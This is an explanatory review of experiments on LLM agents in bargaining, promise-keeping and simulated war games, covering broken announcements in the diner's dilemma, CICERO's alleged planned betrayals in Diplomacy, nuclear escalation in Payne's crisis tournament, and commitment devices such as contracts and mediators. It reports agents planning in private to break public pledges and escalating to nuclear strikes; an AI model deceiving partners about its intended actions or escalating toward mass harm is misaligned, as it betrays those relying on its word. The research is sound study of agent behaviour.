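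Chupilkin also sorted the agents' private explanations by recurring phrases. In the basic version, agents argued for cooperating because the game might go on in 50.8% of explanations, and for attacking as a precaution in 27.9%. With three agents, the first share fell to 41.1% and the second rose to 34.4%. Backward induction rose from 1.2% of explanations to 27.3% when the agents knew which round would be last, and talk of trust or signaling rose from 5.1% to 14.0% when they could send messages.

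These shares reflect the peaceful games more than the wars, because two agents that keep the peace for ten rounds write 20 explanations, whereas two that fight in the first round write only two. Sonnet alone therefore wrote 400 of the roughly 670 explanations in the basic version. When a variant shortened the games, the mix of explanations would have changed even if every agent had reasoned as before.

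### How talk can help without binding anyone

A nonbinding message can still prevent an attack if the game may continue. Suppose a peaceful round is worth 3 to each agent, a surprise attack 5, a mutual attack 1, and being attacked while holding back 0. Each peaceful round has a 50% chance of being followed by another round, so lasting peace is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 6. An agent does better by holding back if it expects the other to hold back (6 against 5), and by attacking if it expects an attack (1 against 0), so peace and war are both equilibria. Holding back is the better choice only if the agent thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

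A pledge of restraint can make an agent think its opponent is more than 50% likely to hold back. The pledge doesn't prove that the sender will hold back, because an agent that plans to attack would also like its opponent to do so. But once both agents believe each other, neither gains by breaking its word. Messages help because the agents have to settle on one of two equilibria.

Promises should not help in the two-period example of a power shift, because B gains by breaking any promise to hand over more than 0.1 tomorrow, even if A believes it completely. The same is true of a pledge about the last round of a game with a known end. Chupilkin did not test messages in a game with a known last round. That test would have shown whether talk restrains LLM agents even where it should have no effect.

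The timing of the attacks casts doubt on whether reading messages made the agents less likely to fight. Each agent writes its message as it chooses its action, and the other agent can read it only in the next round. Yet 33 of the 34 wars with messages began in the first round, compared with 51 first-round wars without messages. No agent had read a message by then, so reassurance from the other side cannot explain the drop. Perhaps the prospect of talking later made peace look easier to sustain, or perhaps the mention of a message channel made the game sound like one about cooperation. An experimenter could test whether the mention of a channel is enough to reduce war by describing it to the agents and then delivering no messages.

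Some agents tried to make their promises more credible. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that any agent wanting to end the peace should announce it one round ahead, so that no one had to fear a surprise attack. But nothing enforced this rule or the pledge it was meant to support, and an agent that has decided to attack does better without giving notice.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), agents did read each other's messages before acting. Pairs of small open models (Gemma 2 9B, Falcon 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B) played four games for ten rounds, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

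Trust is probably not the main reason messages raised cooperation. In Harmony, one of the four games, cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the other does, so players have no temptation to defect. Messages still raised cooperation there about as much as in the prisoner's dilemma. Without messages, the models often played erratically. Qwen agents changed their action after every round in 91.5% of their runs. Averaged over all models and games, messages cut the rate of switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. Messages seem to have steadied the play of weak models, which is useful but has little to do with making a promise credible.

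### Do agents keep their word?

In the diner's dilemma, an agent can gain by breaking a promise. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who eats it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains 3. If one diner promises to order the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, that diner gains 6.8 and the others gain 1.8 each. If all five order the expensive dish, each gains only 2.

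*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this game and five others to test nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3. Each model was told what it had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and then chose its real action in a single round. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

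That average overstates how often the models would betray a partner, because it counts harmless breaches too. The models did not choose their announcements, and Shi and colleagues tested every possible combination, including foolish ones. In one game, a bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go. If all of them have announced that they will go, a player who stays at home avoids a loss and harms nobody. The models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when they could gain harmlessly in this way, and 38.4% of the time when they would gain at the group's expense. The second case is closer to the promises that matter in the bargaining model, though an agent might be more likely to keep a promise it chose itself.

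In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the agents write their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds of the same six games, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. It also rated how much it trusted each of the others.

Whether agents kept their word depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in Weakest Link but broke 61.9% of them in another game. GPT-5.2 broke 15.3% in Weakest Link and 96.7% in the diner's dilemma. The payoffs explain much of this contrast. In Weakest Link, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. If everyone announces 5 and keeps to it, each earns 5, and a player who drops to 4 earns only 4. Nobody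 gains by breaking the promise, so it needs no enforcement. In the diner's dilemma, a player who breaks the promise earns an extra 3.8.

An agent can break its announcement by cooperating, even in the diner's dilemma. Groups of Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements there, almost as many as GPT-5.2 agents, but they did so by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each on average. The GPT-5.2 agents almost always announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one every time and earned 2.00.

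Most of the GPT-5.2 and Llama agents' departures in that game already appeared in their private plans, which suggests that the agents did not change their minds at the last moment. The prompts may have encouraged them to plan departures in advance, since each agent had to state separately what it planned to do and what it would say, and was reminded that its final choice was private. An agent with an ordinary business prompt might not treat what it plans and what it says as separate questions.

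Agents can also become honest without becoming cooperative. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the diner's dilemma, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, all five truthfully announced the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to about 4 on a five-point scale, but their earnings stayed at 2.00. Honest messages did not solve the commitment problem, since each agent could have earned 3 if all of them had been able to bind themselves to the cheap dish.

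Agents that trusted the wrong partners earned less. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. If the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish, Llama must have ordered the cheap one about half the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to different readings of the announcements, which Llama seemed to treat as commitments and the others as cheap talk. Llama did no better when it announced last, after hearing everyone else, and earned slightly less than zero. The gap in earnings appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, even though Llama saw after each round what the others had actually ordered.

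### CICERO and later Diplomacy players

Researchers had already studied broken promises by AI agents in the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players negotiate in private and then all submit their moves at once, and no rule obliges them to keep their agreements. In 2022, Meta's CICERO became the first AI agent to play the full game at a human level, scoring more than twice the human average in 40 online games.

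Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues' *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* describes CICERO, an agent that combined a language model with a separate planning program. The language model wrote messages that matched the move CICERO intended to make at that moment, partly to keep it honest. But the planner recalculated CICERO's intentions every time it sent or received a message, and CICERO played the most recent plan. Its promises could therefore be sincere when made but did not constrain its later moves, which is also the problem with B's promise in the two-period example.

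*AI Deception* (2023) makes the harsher charge that CICERO planned its deceptions in advance and broke deals. In one example, CICERO, playing Austria, agreed not to attack a human playing Russia, but later did.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, counted broken commitments in 24 games between CICERO and people. Of CICERO's messages to people, 0.76% contained a commitment it then broke, compared with 1.5% of people's messages to one another. The rates are low because most messages promise nothing, and rough because only about half of the breaches flagged by the detection software were real. They suggest that CICERO was no less reliable than its human opponents, but cannot show whether it planned particular betrayals.

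People nonetheless suspected CICERO more, marking 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. The players knew they faced a computer and often worked out which opponents it controlled, which may have made them wary. Keeping promises does little to help an agent make a deal if the other side does not expect it to keep them.

CICERO's designers trained it on thousands of human Diplomacy games. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary LLMs play without such training, and used GPT-4o to judge whether four of them kept their promises. On average, the models broke between 35.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi K2) of their promises, and the rate varied with the type of promise.

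| Model | Stay neutral | Not attack | Join an attack | Support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models broke the promises that would most have limited their freedom, but incompetence may explain part of the pattern. A player can stay neutral without giving any particular order, but supporting another player's unit takes a precise order, which these models often got wrong. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the first two columns are better evidence of willingness to keep a promise. They are also closer to the pledges of restraint in theories of war. Still, each figure in those columns comes from only eight games, and several copies of the judge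 reading the same messages agreed 84% of the time.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, and models of similar age differ widely, so the numbers are a poor guide to what any particular agent would do today. The dependence on payoffs is likely to last longer, because a more capable agent should be better at noticing when it would gain by breaking a promise.

### The test nobody has run

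None of these experiments tests the mechanism that Fearon and Powell describe. The prisoner's dilemma and the attack game offer the same temptation in every round. The agents have no stake to divide, so one that fears an attack cannot offer a larger share to prevent it. No agent grows stronger or weaker, so none has a reason to fight now rather than later.

The timing of the attacks does not distinguish them from a war over a power shift, which should also start at once. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) presents a mathematical model of a declining and a rising state. War can come only in the model's first period, because once power has shifted the two sides have nothing left to fight about. An agent that attacks in round one of Chupilkin's game is instead guarding against an attack or seizing an advantage, and it would have had the same choice in round two.

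As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have changed only the future balance of power between LLM agents bargaining over a divisible stake. The game Diplomacy comes close, since players divide a map and each captured center makes its owner stronger. Duffy and colleagues found that the other players' attitude to a model usually worsened as its army grew, as it would if they feared its rising power. But a growing army usually means that someone has just lost territory, which is reason enough for hostility.

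Two other studies each have part of what is needed. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models facing a change in the balance of power always wrote about acting before it was too late, but at least one scenario included an explicit warning that the opportunity might not return. *Age of LLM* (2026) describes a war game with binding settlements, in which models including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2 accepted only 1 of 14 peace proposals and 3 of 46 ceasefires. Enforcement could do little for peace there because the terms were poor. Peace gave each side 1 point and victory gave 3, so a side that thought it had more than a one in three chance of winning had good reason to refuse. The two sides could not agree on a different split.

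The power-shift cells in the earlier design would fill this gap, and the results on promises suggest what to expect. In that game, A expects 1.5 from attacking at once. Suppose B hands over all of today's stake and promises 0.6 of tomorrow's, though by tomorrow it will need to give only 0.1. If A trusts B as Llama trusted the other diners, A will keep the peace and end up with 1.1 if B breaks its promise. The game would then look like successful cooperation, even though A's principal got 0.4 less than it could have expected from attacking.

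If A were more careful, it would ask how often agents like B keep such promises. If B keeps its promise with probability k, peace is worth 1.1 + 0.5k to A, which exceeds 1.5 only when k is above 80%. The nine models in the one-round tests broke their announcements 38.4% of the time when doing so benefited them at others' expense. If B were no more reliable, A should still attack.

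## Conflicts that neither cause explains

Two agents can fight even when each knows everything about the other and the software enforces every promise. In the one-period dispute, where fighting lowers each side's payoff by 0.1, suppose A's chance of winning is 0.8. Any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9 is then better for both than fighting. But if B offers an equal split in every dispute, A will fight, because fighting is worth 0.7 to A. B's expected payoff is then 0.1, whereas offering A 0.75 would have avoided the fight and left B with 0.25. The baseline cell in the earlier design is meant to count fights like this one.

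B bargains by habit, which is one of at least four causes of conflict that Fearon's theory leaves out. An agent may also misjudge its opponent despite having the evidence to do better, as in the auctions where buyers and sellers knew every value and still demanded too much. Its goal or scoring rule may make victory worth more than any settlement, or it may react badly to a deadline. Simple arithmetic errors, like those behind the loss-making contracts in the supply-chain study, can make any of these worse.

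### A tournament of nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London, reports the best-known recent case of AI agents failing to settle. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides announced an action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

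At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached the level of strategic nuclear threats, such as threats to destroy cities. Full strategic war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two were accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's choices, scored at 725 and 950, into strategic war.

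Press accounts give other figures. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in about 75% of games. That figure is close to the average rate per player, not per game. Claude used these weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The 95% in the title of the university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, a lower level of escalation than using the weapons.

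No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions and 18% of those at or above tactical nuclear use, though an appendix to the paper gives 14% for the second figure.

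Wargame studies from 2024, such as *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had already reported escalation by models that are now long obsolete. Newer models have also replaced Payne's three.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne calls the refusal to concede "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The rules of the game explain much of it. In each turn, the side that chooses the more escalated action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of 5 points wins the game. A side that makes even a small concession therefore does worse on territory than if it had returned to its starting line, whatever its opponent does. At best it saves some of its forces, and it can't get a binding promise in return because the game has no way to make one. All eight options for conceding are therefore mistakes for an agent that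 cares only about territory.

Fighting also destroys nothing that counts toward victory. Both sides lose troops and weapons, but any territory one side loses goes to the other. In the bargaining model, cA and cB are therefore both zero, so the bargaining range shrinks to a single point and no deal can leave both sides better off than fighting. An agent that cared about the people in the story, however, would see enormous losses. Payne assumed that the models would pursue their state's security, perhaps with territory as a stand-in, but did not make this goal explicit, so the models had to decide for themselves how to weigh deaths against territory.

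Some scenarios also contained one of Fearon's causes. Gemini chose strategic war on turn 4 of a scenario in which, according to the briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. This kind of first-strike advantage makes peace unsustainable without an enforcer. Another scenario gave a whole mining concession to whichever side held more territory on turn 15, which made the stake indivisible.

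The rules can't explain why models playing under the same ones behaved so differently. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to strategic threats within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling, although one of them was slowly losing territory. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models in scenarios without a deadline. If escalation helps models win, GPT-5.2's restraint in those games needs more explanation than Claude's aggression. Claude also showed some restraint, as it never chose strategic war in any game.

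*Age of LLM* makes the effect of scoring easier to see, because the agents knew how many points each outcome was worth. In this war game, 15 models played 54 matches in which each side tried to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. A victory earned 3 points and peace earned each side 1, so a fight produced 3 points in total and peace only 2, which made peace the wasteful outcome. Each side should accept peace only if its chance of winning is below one third. Both sides' chances can't be that low unless mutual destruction is a serious risk, so two agents that agree on the odds should make peace only if they see such a risk. Mutual destruction would have given both sides nothing, but it never happened.

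The only peace deal to come out of the 14 proposals may therefore have been a bigger mistake than the refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 of the 25 units of uranium it needed for a bomb, and GLM 5.2 had 11. DeepSeek claimed to have all 25 and threatened GLM 5.2 with defeat unless it accepted a draw. GLM 5.2 sensibly accepted, but DeepSeek probably gave up a win by offering the draw.

An ultimatum was the only settlement that beat fighting in total points. A side that surrendered got 0.5 points and the other side got 3, so a side should have surrendered when its chance of winning was below one in six. Agents accepted only 3 of 59 ultimatums. Ordinary private information could explain many of the refusals, because each side's uranium was secret and a losing side often couldn't tell how close its opponent was to building the bomb.

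### Misjudging the opponent

A wrong prediction is a misjudgment only if a careful agent could have avoided it using the available evidence. In the screening example, A does everything right and is still often wrong about B's cost, so those errors are not misjudgments.

Payne asked every model to predict its opponent's next action and showed it the opponent's recent signals and actions. On average, GPT-5.2's predictions were 43 points too low on the escalation ladder, Gemini's were 55 points too high, and Claude's were 6 points too high. Missing information alone should cause errors in both directions, so a lasting bias suggests that an agent is using its evidence badly. The size of the bias is less informative, because the 11 steps of conventional escalation lie between 3 and 100 while the 10 nuclear steps run from 125 to 1,000, so a few unexpected nuclear strikes can dominate the average.

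The most damaging errors came near deadlines. In a game limited to 12 turns, Claude was ahead by 3.98 points on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a recent nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then made a strategic nuclear threat and won. Claude had drawn a fair conclusion from GPT-5.2's past behavior but gave too little weight to the fact that GPT-5.2 was about to lose and had little reason left to hold back.

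The models also misread accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games. In each accident, the software changed one side's action and informed only that side. No model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. Payne sees this as the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances.

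That diagnosis is doubtful. The software altered at most about 15% of nuclear-level actions, whereas Claude went beyond its announced action in 60% to 70% of its choices above 200 points on the ladder. An opponent that assumed Claude meant to escalate would usually have been right. The silence about accidents is also less strange than it looks, because an agent that had escalated on purpose could have called it an accident too, so an opponent would have had little reason to believe the explanation.

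### Fixed bargaining habits

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models adjust their offers to their bargaining position. A seller would accept no less than $225,000 for a house, and a buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated against itself 100 times, and Shah and colleagues compared the models with people who had bargained over the same house. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers and called its central level the anchor.

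People's anchors and typical deals were both close to $230,000. For each of the four models, the buyers' median anchor was $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini also settled at that price, while o4-mini settled at about $226,300 and GPT-4.1-nano at $228,500.

Shah and colleagues then changed the prompts to make one or both sides strong or weak. For example, a strong buyer had other houses to choose from and no hurry, while a weak buyer had a new baby and no other leads. The table shows median prices in thousands of dollars for the four scenarios in which only one side's position changed.

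| Scenario | Expected price | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | High | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak buyer | High | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Strong buyer | Low | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak seller | Low | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |

GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini stayed at opposite ends of the range. With o4-mini, a strong buyer paid the maximum and a strong seller got close to the minimum. Only GPT-4.1-mini moved in the expected direction, and only slightly. Its prices moved more when Shah and colleagues left out the description of the house and the prices of similar ones, a change unrelated to leverage. Its median deal then fell to $225,000 in every scenario.

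The prompts may have caused part of this. The buyer prompts that Shah and colleagues print set a "target price" of $225,000, exactly where most buyers anchored, so an agent that kept returning to that figure may just have been following instructions. The leverage existed only in the story, since both sides' limits stayed the same in every scenario and the agents lost nothing by delaying. But the prompts don't explain why GPT-4.1-nano's buyers paid $10,000 more than their target even when they were in the stronger position.

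All these median prices lie inside the range, so the habits affected who gained rather than whether the sides could settle. Self-play hides the danger that such habits can prevent a deal. A seller that holds out for $235,000 and a buyer that never goes above $225,000 would fail to agree, even though a deal would give them $10,000 to share.

Four small models from one company are not enough to establish Shah and colleagues' conclusion that better models do not negotiate better. Newer models respond to some kinds of leverage. GPT-5.1 sellers, for example, did far better in full-information bargaining when they made the only offer than when they could only reply. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, buyers, including Gemini 3 Pro, adjusted their opening offers to the demand they faced.

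Opening figures still seem to strongly affect the outcome. In the supply-chain games that buyers opened, the final payment was closely correlated with the first one proposed. This need not be a bias, because a buyer's opening offer also revealed its demand, which rational agents would factor into the price. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports irrational concessions mainly in smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini.

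The stronger evidence of habit comes from Cosentino and colleagues, who had Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase. The agents understood the other side's preferences but still let the opening offers shape the final terms, so misjudgment was not the problem. Sellers that received a ranking of the buyer's priorities ended up worse off than sellers that did not, because they used it to accommodate the buyer. Requiring agents to name something they wanted in return before each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

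None of these studies repeats the house sale with the strongest models of late 2026. They suggest that newer models no longer stick to one end of the range regardless of their position, but may still give the first number too much weight.

### Deadlines

Agents can fail to reach a deal because they pay too little attention to a deadline. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) gave pairs of agents four to six minutes to agree on a job contract. Each message used up the time it would take to say aloud. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they were told the time limit only at the start, and in 32% when they also saw the remaining time at every turn.

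The same agents reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations when the limit was set at five to nine messages instead of in minutes. Private information can't account for the difference, because each side's payoffs were private in all these versions. Enforcement can't either, because a deal took effect as soon as one side accepted. The countdown barely changed the quality of the offers, but it made agents much more likely to accept them.

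Not knowing the time was only part of the problem. A reminder to act urgently, without any numbers, produced more deals than the countdown. Telling agents to keep track of the time raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from about 2% to 36% in a later batch, but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. GPT-4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode, did best in the main comparison, with a deal rate of 45% when it was told the time limit once and 72% when it had a countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either condition, so its failures probably had other causes.

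In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 responded to deadlines much more strongly. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in every appearance with one. On the last turn of the contest over mining rights, it was behind and wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat".

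Under those rules the choice can be rational. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and using nuclear weapons subtracts 0.3 from the agent's payoff either way. On the last turn, a side that is behind should use them if they have more than a 30% chance of reversing the outcome. Earlier in the game it could hold back and hope to recover by other means, so the chance would have to be higher. Payne acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate this effect, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In two of them, the briefing included a warning of annihilation or the overthrow of the government.

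Time pressure can also make agreements more frequent but less reliable. In the simulated online marketplace of *BazaarBench* (2026), agents made 1,921 deals under deadline pressure, compared with 1,457 without it. The share of completed purchases that involved a failure by the seller rose from 14% to 19%. There were 170 of these failed purchases under pressure, and in 161 of them the seller had promised the same item to someone else. The agents under pressure also had targets to meet, so the deadline may not be the only cause of these increases. The failure rate did not rise in the market based on GPT-5.5.

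### Bad reasoning or a badly specified goal

Much of the apparent irrationality in these studies may be a sound response to a badly specified goal. An agent that refuses a peace worth 1 point when fighting offers an even chance of 3 is playing well, and so is one that never gives up territory in a game that counts only territory. But the same behavior could also come from an agent that would refuse peace on any terms, and testing only one version of a game can't show which explanation is right.

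An experimenter could separate these explanations by changing only what the rules reward. If peace in *Age of LLM* were worth 2 points to each side instead of 1, both sides would prefer it whenever A's chance of winning was between one third and two thirds. Agents that had refused peace because of the score should then start to accept it in evenly balanced matches. If they still refused, the score was not their reason. Secret uranium would complicate the result, so the experimenter should reveal it in both versions.

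Similar changes would work for the other studies:

| Behavior | Change to the game | What agents should do if they were responding to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Never giving ground in a nuclear crisis | Let the sides sign a binding division of the territory, and deduct points for nuclear damage | Start to make and accept offers |
| Nuclear strikes on the last turn | Divide the prize in proportion to territory held | Strike less often when behind |
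| House buyers anchoring at $225,000 | Remove the target price from the prompt | Adjust their offers to their position |

Misjudgment needs another test, because an agent with a good goal may still forecast wrongly. In Payne's game, the experimenter could replace the agent's forecast with the opponent's actual next action. If the agent escalates just as often, wrong forecasts were not causing the escalation.

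Some evidence already suggests that the scenario affects how far AI players escalate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players held nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson had expected escalation because of earlier studies, so they raised the stakes and gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI escalation and that researchers should find out.

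The differences between Payne's models do not settle the question either. If all three had understood the goal the same way and reasoned well, they should have played more alike. But Payne left the goal open, so GPT-5.2 may have tried to avoid a nuclear war while Claude tried to win a contest, and each may have acted sensibly given its goal. An experimenter could tell every model exactly how many points territory, casualties and nuclear use are worth. If GPT-5.2 and Claude then played alike, they had probably understood the original goal differently. If GPT-5.2 still held back when escalation clearly scored more, its restraint would be a habit that an opponent could exploit.

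## Contracts and mediators with outside enforcement

People often make promises binding by giving someone else the power to enforce them. A buyer will pay in advance if a court can make the seller deliver. An experimenter can provide similar enforcement for LLM agents, because the software that runs a game can also collect payments, carry out promises and make moves for a player. If agents cooperate with this enforcement but defect without it, they probably defect because they cannot commit.

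### Two ways to change a prisoner's dilemma

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player earns one point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the only equilibrium both defect and get 1 each.

A contract with side payments changes what each choice is worth. Suppose the contract lets any player who cooperates collect 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still has 2. If only A cooperates, A ends up with 0 + 2 = 2 and B with 3 − 2 = 1. If neither cooperates, nobody pays and each has 1.

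| A's choice | A's payoff if B cooperates | A's payoff if B defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

With the contract in force, A does better by cooperating even if it expects B to defect, so it does not need to trust B. Any payment above 1 point would have this effect, because the gain from defecting is 1 point.

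The contract takes effect only if both players sign it. Signing cannot hurt either player, since each expects 2 with the contract and 1 without it, so signing and cooperating is an equilibrium. But if one player is going to refuse, the other's signature changes nothing, so both refusing and then defecting is also an equilibrium.

A mediator makes moves for the players who delegate to it, without changing the payoffs. Both players know its plan in advance. If both delegate, it cooperates for both, but if only one does, it defects for that player.

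| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse for A than its other two choices, and it is better than both if B delegates too. This depends on the mediator defecting for a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated for that player instead, B could defect and take 3 points, and the players would face the original dilemma again.

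Even a binding promise would not be enough if only one side made it. If A commits itself to cooperate no matter what, B still earns 3 by defecting. Tewolde and colleagues therefore let a contract take effect only when everyone has accepted it. They cite a 2005 result by Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that binding offers of side payments also fail in the prisoner's dilemma if each player makes them unilaterally.

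### Four devices compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and mediators alongside repetition and reputation, which need no enforcer. Under repetition, the same players met again and remembered what had happened. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see each new partner's record. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another.

The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played every combination of opponents in four games and had instructions to maximize their own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the games were:

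- A public goods game, in which three players each keep 1 point or contribute it to a pool. The software multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally.
- A traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. The cheaper seller earns its price plus 2, and the other earns that same price minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other.
- A trust game, in which an investor decides whether to entrust money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

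In theory, all four devices can solve all four games. Tewolde and colleagues prove that if every player prefers some outcome to an equilibrium of the original game, each device has an equilibrium that produces the better outcome. Repetition and reputation work this way only if another round is likely enough. Reputation also requires that players can see how their partner's earlier partners behaved.

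The proof relies on the threat that everyone will return to the old equilibrium if anyone stops playing their part in the better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of another round, lasting cooperation earns each player 2 points in each of five expected rounds, or 10 in total. A player who defects gets 3 at once and then 1 in each of four expected further rounds, or 7 in total.

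The table shows the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games come from rescaling the published average payoffs in the same way.

| Device | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
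| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Without a commitment device, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. The jump from 7% to 80% is good evidence that these agents had failed to cooperate because they couldn't commit, not because they lacked skill. The agents also had to design the contracts and mediators themselves. Each agent proposed one, all of them voted, and they then played under the winning proposal.

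### Why the devices worked unequally

The theorem shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. The players still have to find it and expect one another to follow it, and the devices differ in how much of this they leave to the agents.

Once a good contract is in force, an agent only has to compare a few numbers to see that cooperating gives it the highest payoff, whatever the others do. Of the contracts that agents proposed, 94% had this property in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. One well-designed proposal was often enough, since the agents could vote for it and usually signed it afterwards.

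Mediators did about as well as contracts in three of the four games. Nearly all of the contracts' lead comes from the public goods game, which has three players, any one of whom can prevent full cooperation by staying out. Agents proposed unsuitable mediators more often in that game than in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also failed to delegate consistently even when the winning mediator was good. GPT-4o sometimes recognized that delegating was its best choice but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

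Cooperation through repetition requires an agent to give up a sure gain now because it expects others to reward it later. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before they had seen any other player defect.

Reputation did worst because the agents made poor use of the records. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. Agents achieved 32% of the gain when they saw only the partner's own record, but just 23% when they also saw the records of earlier partners, which the theorem requires.

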